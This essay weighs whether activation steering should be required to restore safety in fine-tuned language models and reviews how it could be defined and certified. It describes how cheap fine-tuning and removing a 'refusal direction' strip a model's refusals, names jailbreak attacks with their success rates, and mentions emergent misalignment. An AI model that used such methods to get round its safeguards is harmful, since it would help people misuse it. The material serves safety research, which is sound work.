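# Should activation steering be required for fine-tuned language models, and how could it be certified?

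## Customised models and how fine-tuning weakens their safety

A customised model is a language model that someone has fine-tuned, or trained further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, to suit their own task, domain or style. A hospital might use clinical notes, and a software firm its own code. The original developer has usually trained the model to refuse requests for help with things like malware or bombs, and fine-tuning can weaken that training even when the new examples have nothing to do with safety. Activation steering is one proposed remedy. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which computes long lists of numbers called activations. Steering changes these numbers while the model runs to alter its behaviour, without changing its stored weights. Whether steering should be required, and how anyone could prove that it works, depends first on how much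 fine-tuning weakens a model's safety.

Weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how a model behaves. A developer first trains a model to predict the next word across a large body of text. The resulting model can continue a passage but is poor at following instructions or refusing them. Further training then produces a model that answers some questions and refuses others. This safety-trained model is called the aligned base when a customiser starts from it. All the fine-tuned models made from one aligned base form a base family, and each saved version of a model's weights is a checkpoint.

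### Who fine-tunes, and how

Full fine-tuning can adjust every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r (the rank) is small. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers for that matrix, less than 1 per cent of the 16.8 million in W. The customiser can store the correction in a small separate file, called an adapter, and load it on top of the base model.

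Fine-tuning can greatly improve a model's performance on a task. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues used LoRA to raise the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B on school mathematics problems from 9.7 to 35.8 per cent (*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, 2026). Llama-3.2-1B is a small open model from Meta, with about a billion weights. Developers also like small models because they can fine-tune them on consumer hardware, as Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues note in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025).

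People can customise a model by downloading an open-weight one and training it themselves, or by sending examples to a company that trains its closed model for them and keeps the weights. According to *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all offered customers some means of fine-tuning by January 2024 or had announced plans to. Customised open-weight models are easier to count. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) found 845 fine-tuned versions and 617 adapters of Llama-3.2-1B alone in a January 2026 snapshot of Hugging Face, a large public repository of models.

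### Refusal, harmful responses and over-refusal

Researchers usually measure a model's safety by sending it a fixed list of harmful requests, called a benchmark, and calculating the share it complies with rather than refuses. This share is the harmful-response rate. Benchmarks contain hundreds or thousands of requests, so a second language model, called the judge, normally reads and labels the responses.

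Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, as when a model declines to explain how to kill a frozen program because the question contains the word "kill". Researchers measure it with lists of harmless questions that look alarming. The over-refusal rate should be considered alongside the harmful-response rate, because a model that refuses every request gives no harmful responses but is useless. Safety drift is the change that fine-tuning causes in how a model responds to harmful and harmless requests, relative to the aligned base model.

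### Ten examples and twenty cents

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues at Princeton, Stanford, Virginia Tech and IBM started this line of research in 2023. They ran three fine-tuning experiments on two models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT, and Meta's open Llama-2-Chat. Several of the researchers summarised the experiments for policymakers in the Stanford HAI brief.

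In one experiment, the researchers acted as attackers and trained the models on openly harmful examples. Ten examples were enough to make both models comply with most of the harmful requests in the test. The attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, run through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, cost less than $0.20. The fine-tuned model also helped with tasks the ten examples did not cover, such as writing malware. The researchers concluded that the training had removed a general restraint on what the models could already do, rather than teaching them new misbehaviour.

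Another experiment used examples with no harmful content that pushed the model towards doing whatever the user asked. Fine-tuning on 10 to 100 of these examples also produced a model that answered a broad range of harmful requests. A provider who screens training data for harmful text would not have caught them.

The remaining experiment is the most relevant to a requirement on ordinary customisers. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on popular, benign datasets, and the models then complied with more harmful requests, though safety fell less than in either attack. This result suggests that a customer with no bad intent can unknowingly weaken a model's safeguards. Stanford HAI added that no mitigation available at the time was guaranteed to prevent such weakening, and that a closed model which customers may fine-tune carries nearly the same risk as an open one.

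### What repeat experiments confirmed and corrected

Fraser and colleagues, at the National Research Council of Canada, tested whether the benign-data result holds when fine-tuning is repeated. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral's 7B model on two general question-and-answer datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, each cut to 14,624 examples. They repeated every run five times with a different random seed (the number that sets the order of the data and other chance elements). They then tested each checkpoint on SORRY-Bench, a list of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories. The harmful-response rate rose substantially in all four pairings of model and dataset.

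How far compliance rose depended partly on chance. After four passes through the Dolly data, one Llama model complied with 73 per cent of the requests, while another, identical except for its random seed, complied with 82 per cent. Chance also affects each response. One fine-tuned Llama was asked twice for abuse aimed at Asian students, and it rebuked the user in one response but produced xenophobic text in the other. A single run therefore cannot show that one fine-tuned model is a few percentage points safer than another.

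To find the cause, Fraser and colleagues then kept the questions from both datasets but replaced the human answers with ones the Llama model had written itself, and fine-tuned on those. Safety fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the damage comes from content or a format that is new to the model rather than from the training process itself.

This study describes both open models as instruction-tuned, but its footnotes link to the versions that Meta and Mistral released without instruction training. If the links are right, the models were not aligned before fine-tuning, and part of the measured rise may come from their learning to answer requests of any kind.

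By contrast, when the team fine-tuned the study's closed model, GPT-4o-mini, on the same data through OpenAI's service, its harmful-response rate fell below that of the original. The service's log recorded a safety evaluation, and the researchers inferred that OpenAI had built safeguards into the process. The twenty-cent attack of 2023 is therefore a poor guide to what a hosted service permitted two years later.

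Vishnubhotla and colleagues, a second Canadian team with several of the same members, fine-tuned four models, from one to eight billion weights, on five benign datasets with four LoRA settings each. After every pass through the data, they tested the models on 1,840 harmful questions. Safety generally fell during the first two passes and then recovered. By the fifth pass, only Llama-3.2-1B was still more harmful on average than before fine-tuning. Qwen3-4B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, started with a harmful-response rate of 27 per cent and mostly ended up safer. Customisers tend to keep the last checkpoint because it is the most accurate at the task, so users may often never encounter the early drop in safety. Why safety recovers is unknown, and it does not always do so. In the experiments of Fraser and colleagues, the harmful-response rate kept rising or stayed high.

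Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmark and judge. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics and found it safer than the base model on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on questions from BeaverTails, another benchmark. One of their judges labels a response by whether it contains harmful content, and the other by whether it complies with the request. These labels can differ because a model can comply with a bad request in a harmless way. For Llama-3.2-1B, the two scores often moved in opposite directions during training.

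Incoherent output distorted some of the safety scores. After training on ARC, a dataset of multiple-choice science questions with one-letter answers, Qwen3-4B began to answer harmful questions with single letters too. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, labelled many of those letters unsafe. The most accurate checkpoint had a harmful-response rate of 48.7 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for the base model. The model had lost the ability to reply in sentences, but anyone who saw only those two figures would conclude that its safety had collapsed. The team recommends publishing a measure of coherence beside every safety score. A rule that a customised model must be "no less safe than its base" would be ambiguous unless it specified the benchmark and the judge and ruled out incoherent output.

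### An audit of models that people have published

These experiments used models that researchers had fine-tuned themselves. In November 2026 Han and Takahashi, of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, published an audit of models that other people had made and released. (They did it to test a repair of their own, a small weight edit that they take from the aligned base.)

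The researchers began with open models of one to two billion weights released since September 2024 and collected 2,688 derivatives of the four models with the most fine-tuned versions. A keyword filter on the published descriptions left 1,298. A language model then checked whether each description stated the task, the training method, the dataset, and any safety intent or measure. Only 147 mentioned safety. The researchers hand-picked a varied set from the better-documented models and kept two families, with eight derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B and four of Qwen3-1.7B. They deliberately included models whose makers had trained them on harmful dialogue or removed their tendency to refuse requests, so the averages do not represent public models in general.

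The audit scores each model from 0 to 100 on four measures, using 15 public benchmarks:

- Safety is 100 minus the harmful-response rate, in per cent, on five benchmarks of harmful requests and attempts to trick the model.
- Cyber misuse is the same calculation on five benchmarks of requests for help with hacking and similar tasks.
- Over-refusal is 100 minus the share of harmless requests refused, on three benchmarks.
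- General ability is accuracy on two benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

A higher score is better on all four. The loss is the aligned base's score minus the derivative's, so a positive number in the table means the derivative is worse than its base.

| Derivative and its purpose | Safety | Cyber misuse | Over-refusal | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-1B family** | | | | |
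| Pre-instruct release (no instruction training) | +17.5 | +34.5 | −3.5 | +13.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO (conversation, content safety) | +14.2 | +29.9 | +0.8 | +12.5 |
| Instruct-v2-FC (calling software functions) | +5.7 | −4.3 | +1.7 | +12.0 |
| code-instruct (writing code) | +3.1 | +2.1 | −12.6 | +12.4 |
| CyberXP Agent (assessing cyber threats) | +2.0 | −16.2 | −10.3 | +9.9 |
| Abliterated (refusal removed) | +1.9 | −0.7 | +2.0 | +1.9 |
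| APIGen-FC (calling software functions) | +1.1 | +4.9 | +0.9 | +8.7 |
| Vikhr-Instruct (step-by-step instructions) | −6.2 | −11.6 | +0.5 | +5.4 |
| *Mean of eight* | *+4.9* | *+4.8* | *−2.6* | *+9.5* |
| **Qwen3-1.7B family** | | | | |
| Sushi-Coder (competitive programming) | +13.5 | +15.8 | +9.0 | +16.9 |
| hh_harmful (harmful dialogue) | +2.7 | −2.9 | +18.6 | +5.9 |
| DynaGuard (screening content) | −0.5 | +4.3 | +23.0 | +13.6 |
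| Qwen3-1.7B-FC (tool use) | −18.5 | −8.2 | +29.7 | +0.6 |
| *Mean of four* | *−0.7* | *+2.3* | *+20.1* | *+9.2* |

The Llama group lost 4.9 points of safety on average, but that average includes the version of Llama-3.2-1B that Meta released before instruction training (the first row). That model is not a customised version of the aligned base, so its low score is not evidence of drift. Without it, the mean safety loss is about 3.1 points and the mean cyber loss falls from 4.8 points to 0.6.

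Two more rows, Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct, may not belong either. Han and Takahashi also measured how far each model's weights lie from those of the aligned base at one middle layer. The distance is the same 18.3 per cent for these two models and the pre-instruct release, compared with 0.9 to 3.8 per cent for the other five. Most likely the two models were built from the pre-instruct release and so never had the aligned base's safety training to lose. The remaining five lost less than one point of safety on average and became better at refusing cyber misuse.

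The Qwen group, by contrast, lost no safety on average, but all four models refused far more harmless requests than their base did. Qwen3-1.7B-FC, the extreme case, gained 18.5 points on safety and lost 29.7 on over-refusal, as one would expect of a model that had learned to refuse nearly everything. Sushi-Coder, trained on ordinary programming data, lost more safety than the model trained on harmful dialogue. Han and Takahashi conclude that a buyer cannot predict a model's score from its stated task or from a safety note in its description.

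They ran the same tests on four derivatives each of two larger models. The Llama-3.1-8B group gained 1.4 points on safety and lost 8.4 on cyber misuse, while the Qwen3.5-27B group lost 2.3 on safety and almost nothing on cyber misuse. General ability fell the most on average in every group except the small Qwen one. Drift therefore varies across families and across models within a family.

The audit could also understate the problem. Every model ran with a standing instruction to refuse unsafe requests, which a customised model in real use may lack. The baseline is also low, because the aligned Llama-3.2-1B scored only 55.8 on safety. Three judge models assigned the labels by majority vote and often disagreed, so the researchers treat the exact number of points as a rough guide.

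### Training a model to reason

A popular form of further training teaches a model to write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) at Cognizant AI Lab report that unsafe responses rose with reasoning in every model family they compared.

Only part of their evidence concerns fine-tuning. The most direct comparison covers just one pair of models, the reasoning model VibeThinker-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, which its developers built it from. On 200 harmful requests with eight responses to each, the judge rated 15.4 per cent of VibeThinker's complete responses unsafe and 10.5 per cent of Qwen's. In a separate test, VibeThinker failed to reach a final answer on more than a third of the prompts in one benchmark, which makes its rates hard to compare with those of models that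 always finish.

The team also tracked the safety of OLMo 3, an open model whose developers publish checkpoints from each stage of training. On SORRY-Bench, the raw model gave unsafe final answers to 39 per cent of requests, the finished instruction-following version to 3.9 per cent and the finished reasoning version to 7.6 per cent. The gap between the two finished versions may not be due to reasoning alone, because they also differ in training data and objectives. The instruction-following version's unsafe rate was lowest after its first training stage, at 3.0 per cent, so safety did not improve steadily throughout training.

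The cleanest experiment compared Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on and off, which requires no fine-tuning or change to the weights. Turning reasoning on raised the share of unsafe final answers at all four sizes, from 47.1 to 52.8 per cent in the smallest model and from 18.3 to 20.0 per cent in the largest, where the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When Latif and colleagues also counted harmful content in the reasoning trace, the increases were larger and clear at every size. A deployer can therefore change a model's safety by changing a setting, so a safety test in one mode does not show that the model is safe in the other.

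### What safety drift should not be confused with

Some people remove safeguards on purpose. Fraser and colleagues cite work by Simon Lermen and Charlie Rogers-Smith, who cheaply fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 chat models and Mistral's Mixtral until they refused only about 1 per cent of unsafe instructions, where the originals had refused all of them. Another group did the same to GPT-4 with 340 examples. The audit found smaller drops in safety among its refusal-removed models, and the 8B model that its maker labelled "uncensored" scored 3.8 points safer than its base. Either the methods used on these public models remove refusal poorly or the audit is poor at detecting its removal. Deliberate removal matters for policy because a duty to steer a customised model relies on the deployer being willing to leave the steering on, and a person who wants refusal gone will switch it off.

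A loss of ability can look like a loss of safety, as with the one-letter answers, but it can also hide one. A model too weak to write working malware may comply with the request and do no harm, and a garbled response may be counted as a refusal. A steering method that strengthens refusal cannot restore lost ability, so evidence that customised models got worse overall does not justify requiring such a method.

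Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that follows from narrow training. In a 2025 experiment described by Fraser and colleagues, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code and found that it then behaved badly on unrelated queries. Ordinary drift means that a model complies with harmful requests more often. A model with emergent misalignment may misbehave even when the request is harmless, so testing it only with harmful requests can miss the problem, and a method that makes it refuse those requests may not fix it.

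### The argument for a requirement

The evidence so far supports the claim that customisation often weakens safety, but not that it nearly always does, or that a model's stated purpose predicts the damage. The full case for compulsory steering starts with this claim but needs six premises. If any of them is false, the case does not justify requiring steering in particular.

1. Customisation often weakens the safety behaviour of the aligned base, including when the customiser means no harm.
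2. Steering can restore the behaviour that fine-tuning weakened.
3. The repair holds on fine-tuned models that nobody has tested, since a new one appears faster than anyone can study it.
4. The costs of steering, among them over-refusal and lost ability, and any new risks that it brings are acceptable.
5. No other safeguard, such as a separate model that screens inputs and outputs, does as well for the cost.
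6. Someone who is able to apply steering can be held to it, and an outsider can check that they have done so.

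## What activation steering does to a fine-tuned model

Supporters of compulsory steering assume that it can restore the refusals that fine-tuning has weakened. Whether it does depends on what steering changes inside the model and how well the size of that change matches the size of the damage.

### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each one. In Llama-2-7B-chat, the list has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Each layer adds to the list in two steps. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a step called the MLP works on each token separately. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the list for the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

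A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and a steering method picks one direction in that space. Projecting an activation onto that direction gives a single number, which measures how far the activation lies along it. Steering can work only to the extent that the behaviour depends on such a number.

### Finding the refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues introduced the standard method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) and applied it to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights.

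1. Run 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests through the model. Record the activations at every layer for the last few tokens of the prompt, which are formatting tokens that come after the user's request and just before the reply.
2. For each layer and token position, average the activations of the harmful requests, then those of the harmless ones.
3. Subtract one average from the other: r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless). This gives one candidate direction for each layer and position.
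4. Test every candidate on 32 more requests of each kind. A good one makes the model refuse harmless requests when added and comply with harmful ones when removed, and its removal barely changes the model's response to harmless requests. Keep the best.

The search leaves out the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might encode only the first word of a refusal, such as the "I" of "I cannot". The best layer varies a lot between models. It was layer 12 of 32 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and layer 62 of 80 in the largest Qwen.

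When Arditi and colleagues added the direction r at the layer it came from, the models refused even harmless requests. Google's Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous". Removing r made the models comply with harmful requests. The method builds on contrastive activation addition, which Nina Panickssery and others published in 2023. That technique takes the difference between a model's activations on contrasting examples of a trait, such as flattery, and adds it back to strengthen or weaken the trait.

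Later work has complicated the idea of a single refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that directions found by optimisation produce refusal slightly better than a difference of averages does in most models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracts a separate direction from each test dataset and compares them across categories of request. So r is an estimate that depends on the prompts used to compute it.

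In a fine-tuned model, how those prompts are sorted also matters. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) sorts them by whether the model refused, rather than by whether the request was harmful. The two methods give nearly the same groups for a well-aligned model, but they differ for a model that has drifted, because it now complies with some harmful requests. The paper also reports that adding and removing the direction had the intended effects on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the recipe still works on models newer than those of 2024.

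### Adding the direction back

The simplest form of steering adds the same vector to every activation at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αr

Here h is the activation, α is a number that sets the strength, and h′ is the result. If r has length 1, the addition raises the projection by exactly α.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model refuses whenever the projection is above 4. Before fine-tuning, a typical harmful request has a projection of 6, so the model refuses it. Fine-tuning lowers the projection to 3, and the model complies. Steering with α = 2 raises it to 5 and restores the refusal. But steering also raises the projection of a harmless borderline request, such as a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, from 2.5 to 4.5. The model then refuses that request too, which is called over-refusal.

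A smaller α, between 1 and 1.5, would avoid the mistake by lifting the harmful request above 4 while leaving the harmless one below it. The range is narrow because fine-tuning has left the two requests only 0.5 apart, and adding a constant to both cannot change that gap. Adding 2 to everything has the same effect as lowering the refusal threshold from 4 to 2. If fine-tuning had moved the two requests to the same point, no value of α would separate them.

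In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found something like this in a real model, a version of Llama-2-7B-chat that others had fine-tuned on medical text. They projected 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests onto three versions of the refusal direction. On all three, the two groups lay closer together, relative to their spread, in the medical model than in the original. When they tried constant addition on five fine-tuned models, the refusal rate on harmless instructions rose by 89 to 99 percentage points. A lower α would have caused fewer of these refusals, but a method that makes models refuse nearly everything at one setting needs careful tuning for each model.

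### Steering only some requests

Conditional steering adds the vector only when a request looks harmful. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced the best-known version, called CAST. It uses

h′ = h + f·α·v

where v is a vector that produces refusal and f is a switch, equal to 1 or 0. To set the switch, the method measures how closely the activation at an early layer lines up with another vector, the condition vector, and compares the result with a threshold.

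The researchers built the condition vector from 4,050 machine-written harmful requests and as many harmless ones, then searched for the layer and threshold that best separated the two groups. In Hermes 2 Pro, a third-party chat model built on Llama 3, steering turned on when the similarity measured at layer 7 was *below* 0.048. Whether harmful requests fall above or below the threshold can change from one layer to another, so these settings apply only to the model they came from.

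On 450 harmful requests, CAST raised the refusal rate from 19.3 to 83.3 per cent in Hermes 2 Pro, from 45.8 to 90.7 per cent in Qwen 1.5 Chat and from 53.1 to 86.2 per cent in a version of OLMo. The refusal rate on 500 harmless requests rose by only 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points.

Chhabra and colleagues got a very different result, with CAST raising the refusal rate on harmless instructions by 56 to 66 points. Both teams took their harmless instructions from Alpaca, so the choice of dataset does not explain the conflict. The models differ, and a misplaced threshold could account for a gap this large. The original test may also have been too easy. Lee and colleagues used Alpaca for the harmless side of the condition vector as well, so the switch may partly have learned to recognise Alpaca's style. Other teams tune the threshold finely; *PatchBench* (2026), for example, searches from 0 to 1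 in steps of 0.001. Until someone runs both set-ups on the same fine-tuned models, a low over-refusal rate for CAST can be claimed only for the particular calibrated models tested.

Steering also depends on when the check runs. The original description allows the switch to respond to text the model has generated, but *C-ΔΘ* (2026) notes that the official code checks only once, while the model processes the prompt. In that implementation, a request that looks harmless gets no steering, even if the answer turns harmful halfway through.

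### Holding activations within a normal range

Activation capping intervenes only when a projection leaves its usual range. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues at Anthropic, Oxford and the MATS research programme developed it in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), while studying how a chat model slips out of its trained character during a conversation.

They first asked three open models to play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded 1,200 responses for each. The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation when it behaves as an ordinary assistant, minus its average across the characters. In simulated conversations about coding or writing, activations stayed near the assistant end. In conversations about a user's emotional troubles or the model's own nature, they moved away from it, and harmful responses were more common at that distance. Capping puts a floor under the projection:

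h′ = h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto v, and τ is the floor. If τ is 5 and the projection is 6, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the projection is 3, the minimum is −2, and subtracting −2v raises the projection to 5.

The method suits this axis because projections in ordinary use are already high. It would fail on the refusal direction in the earlier example, where harmless requests have low projections, because a floor of 5 would raise them all past the refusal threshold.

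Lu and colleagues set the threshold τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their recorded responses. They had to cap several neighbouring layers at once to get a useful effect, and used layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They tested 1,100 prompts that tell the model to adopt a character willing to help with something harmful. Without capping, these attacks succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time across the three models. Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent in Qwen and Llama and did not lower scores on four tests of ability, including mathematics and instruction-following.

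After a 60 per cent cut from rates that high, roughly a quarter to a third of the attacks still work. The team also chose the layers and the floor on the same benchmarks they reported, which tends to make results look better than they are. The larger limitation is that they studied drift within a conversation in models whose weights had not changed. Capping may help a fine-tuned model too, but this experiment is not evidence that it does.

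*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that floors set on English text in Qwen3-32B do not carry over to other languages. Where a language's normal activations lie below the English floor, capping alters ordinary responses instead of making only occasional corrections. Fine-tuning could shift a model's normal range in the same way, so the floor might need to be reset afterward.

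### SPECTRA: steering through a weight edit

Steering a model at run time requires code wherever the model runs, and an operator can leave it out. Chhabra and colleagues at Ohio State University instead build the steering into the model's weights. Their method, SPECTRA, requires no further training.

1. Extract a refusal direction r₁ from the aligned base, using the recipe above.
2. Choose a weight matrix W in the fine-tuned model that writes to the residual stream, either the output of the attention step or that of the MLP. Run harmful prompts through the model and record what W produces.
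3. Find the directions that account for most of this output. Let Π be the operation that keeps the part of an activation lying along those directions and discards the rest.
4. Replace W with W′ = W + α·r₁r₁ᵀΠW.

The central theorem concerns what the edited matrix does to an input x. The old output is h = Wx. Substituting W′ for W gives

h′ = Wx + α·r₁r₁ᵀΠWx = h + (α·r₁ᵀΠh)·r₁ = h + βr₁, where β = α·r₁ᵀΠh

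The edit is therefore exactly equivalent to adding the refusal direction at run time with a strength β that depends on the input. This equivalence holds for any model, but whether β is large for harmful requests and close to zero for harmless ones is an empirical question.

The researchers expect Π to be selective for harmful requests because they build it from harmful prompts, but it is not very selective. It keeps 2,096 or 3,096 of 4,096 dimensions in the Llama models and about half to two-thirds in the Gemma models, so much of a harmless activation probably passes through as well. Most of the selectivity must then come from the other factor in β, the projection onto r₁, which tends to be larger for harmful requests.

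#### Which model's direction, at which layer

Fine-tuning can change which layer has the clearest refusal direction. The recipe picked layer 14 in Llama-2-7B-chat and layer 13 in the medical version. The researchers tested directions from both models at both layers, using a simpler edit that leaves Π out. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better. GCG is an automated attack that adds a computed string of characters to the request, and "altered sampling" means the attacker changes how the model picks its next word.

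| Direction added to the medical model | Layer | Plain requests | Altered sampling, chat format | Altered sampling, no chat format | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 1.4 | 18.4 | 31 |
| From the aligned base (r₁) | 13 | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 | 4 |
| From the aligned base (r₁) | 14 | 1 | 3.2 | 11.6 | 20 |
| From the medical model (r₂) | 13 | 0 | 2.0 | 16.4 | 25 |
| From the medical model (r₂) | 14 | 1 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 27 |
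| Difference (r₂ − r₁) | 13 | 3 | 8.0 | 13.6 | 4 |
| Difference (r₂ − r₁) | 14 | 1 | 4.6 | 14.4 | 18 |

The aligned base's direction worked best when the researchers added it at the fine-tuned model's layer. Moving it by one layer raised the success rate of the GCG attack from 4 to 20 per cent. However, these results come from only one model, and every edit made the altered-sampling attack slightly more successful in the normal chat format.

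Further measurements suggest that the edit compensates downstream for a weaker signal from earlier layers. In the medical model, layer 13's output along each refusal direction is about a quarter smaller than in the aligned base, and almost none of this loss comes from changes to layer 13's own weights. The loss is about the same for both directions, so it does not explain why r₁ is better. The two directions differ at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its reply. There, the push along r₁ was much stronger for harmful requests than for harmless ones, while the push along r₂ was only slightly stronger.

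#### Results on five models

Chhabra and colleagues then applied the full method to five publicly available fine-tuned models. The figures are percentage success rates before and after the edit. GPTFuzz and TAP are attacks that rewrite the request automatically.

| Fine-tuned model | Plain requests | Harmful requests in its own field | GCG | Altered sampling | GPTFuzz | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
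| Llama-2 medical | 0 → 0 | 28.8 → 11.6 | 31 → 6 | 18.4 → 9.6 | 8.8 → 0 | 22 → 0 |
| Llama-2 law | 0 → 0 | 17.0 → 6.5 | 66 → 43 | 29.6 → 23.2 | 15.0 → 13.0 | 58 → 0 |
| Llama-2 finance | 0 → 0 | 8.5 → 7.1 | 62 → 47 | 29.0 → 29.0 | 7.8 → 7.8 | 28 → 0 |
| Gemma-2 medical | 1 → 0 | 20.0 → 5.4 | 36 → 0 | 9.4 → 5.6 | 68.6 → 7.0 | 36 → 0 |
| Gemma-2 finance | 21 → 0 | 71.8 → 7.0 | 66 → 1 | 49.2 → 16.0 | 64.7 → 0 | 8 → 10 |

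On 1,000 harmless Alpaca instructions, the refusal rate changed by −0.8 to +1.3 points. Scores on tests of general and professional knowledge mostly rose or fell by a few points. The largest loss was 5 points, for the Gemma finance model on one reading test.

These are the best results for a steering-like repair of fine-tuned models among the methods described here, but they establish less than the word "restoring" implies. All three Llama models already refused every plain harmful request before the edit. Only the Gemma finance model had clearly lost ordinary refusal on the general test, so the evidence that the edit repairs refusal comes mainly from that model and from the field-specific requests. The comparison also leaves out the aligned base models, so it can't show how much of the original safety came back or whether fine-tuning caused the weakness. Alpaca instructions are mostly bland,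 so the test contains few borderline requests, like the one in the worked example, that would reveal over-refusal.

The models are also old. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and Gemma 2 from 2024, and neither writes a reasoning trace before answering. A regulator could not assume that the same edit works on the models customisers use now.

### Is the push weakest where drift is worst?

The formula for β makes the push proportional to the remaining refusal signal, so a model that has lost most of that signal gets a small push when it needs a large one. Chhabra and colleagues do not discuss this weakness.

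With the invented numbers from before, if r₁ has length 1, Π is left out, and α = 0.5, the edit multiplies every projection by 1.5. The model still refuses when the projection is above 4.

| Request | Projection after fine-tuning | With a constant push of 2 | With a proportional push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, mild drift | 3 | 5 (refuses) | 4.5 (refuses) |
| Harmless, borderline | 2.5 | 4.5 (over-refusal) | 3.75 (answers) |
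| Harmful, severe drift | 1 | 3 (complies) | 1.5 (complies) |
| Harmful, signal reversed | −1 | 1 (complies) | −1.5 (complies) |

With mild drift, the proportional push is clearly better. It widens the gap between the harmful and the borderline request from 0.5 to 0.75, while constant addition leaves the gap unchanged. This may partly explain why SPECTRA causes so little over-refusal. With severe drift, the proportional push adds only 0.5 to the request with a projection of 1, which needs more than 3. When the projection is negative, it pushes in the wrong direction. Raising α to 3.5 would add enough to the request with a projection of 1, but it would also raise the borderline request to 11.25.

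The published results neither confirm nor rule out this pattern. The Gemma finance model had the highest success rates before the edit on most tests and improved the most, which is the opposite of what the formula alone would predict. But a high rate of harmful answers does not show that the signal has gone, since the signal may still be strong but have less effect on the model's answers. The researchers measured the remaining signal in only one model, the medical Llama, which had kept about three-quarters of it. They also chose α separately for each model, and a larger α can hide a weaker signal. For the attention step, α ranged from 0.01 for the Gemma models to 0.1 for two of the Llama models.

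A direct test would fix α within a base family, measure the remaining signal in many fine-tuned versions, and compare it with how much refusal recovers. It should include models whose makers removed refusal deliberately, as in Han and Takahashi's audit, because a proportional method has the least to amplify in them. Until someone runs this test, the formula is a good reason not to assume that steering that works on mildly drifted models will also work on badly drifted ones.

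### What a rule would have to count as steering

A rule that named steering would need to define it. The obvious definition, a change to activations while the model runs, would treat some equivalent methods differently. It includes constant addition, CAST and capping but excludes SPECTRA, even though SPECTRA's edited matrix produces the same output as a run-time push of strength β. Arditi and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for removing a direction. Constant addition can also be made permanent, since adding αr to a layer's output is the same as storing αr as a fixed term in that layer. CAST and capping have no equally simple permanent version because each involves a switch that a single matrix cannot reproduce.

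Developers' own descriptions will not settle what counts as activation steering. *A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering* (Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) describes adding a vector to the "self-attention weights", though the method works on activations and leaves the stored weights alone. A definition also should not mention refusal, because this method computes a vector for each category of harm and steers the model towards a safe answer instead of a refusal. On one set of harmful questions, it cut unsafe responses from Llama-3-8B from between 80 and 92.5 per cent to zero, but coherence fell by about one point on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 4. A definition should not require addition either, since *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) lists methods that rotate the activation or compute a new vector for each input.

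It is harder to say whether a small network that reads a model's activations and triggers refusals counts as steering. *Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activations of Llama-2-7B-chat to flag suspicious prompts. The system is conditional steering if a flagged prompt triggers a steering vector. If the prompt triggers a stock refusal instead, the model's activations are unchanged, and the probe works like an external classifier, except that it reads the model's activations. A rule should treat a probe used this way as a classifier, because it fails by missing suspicious prompts or flagging harmless ones, not by damaging the model's answers.

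The same researchers prepared a model for steering in advance. Strong steering vectors had lowered the quality of ordinary answers, so they first trained the model to give nearly the same responses to harmless prompts with and without a vector. The training minimised

E[D(steered output ‖ unsteered output)]

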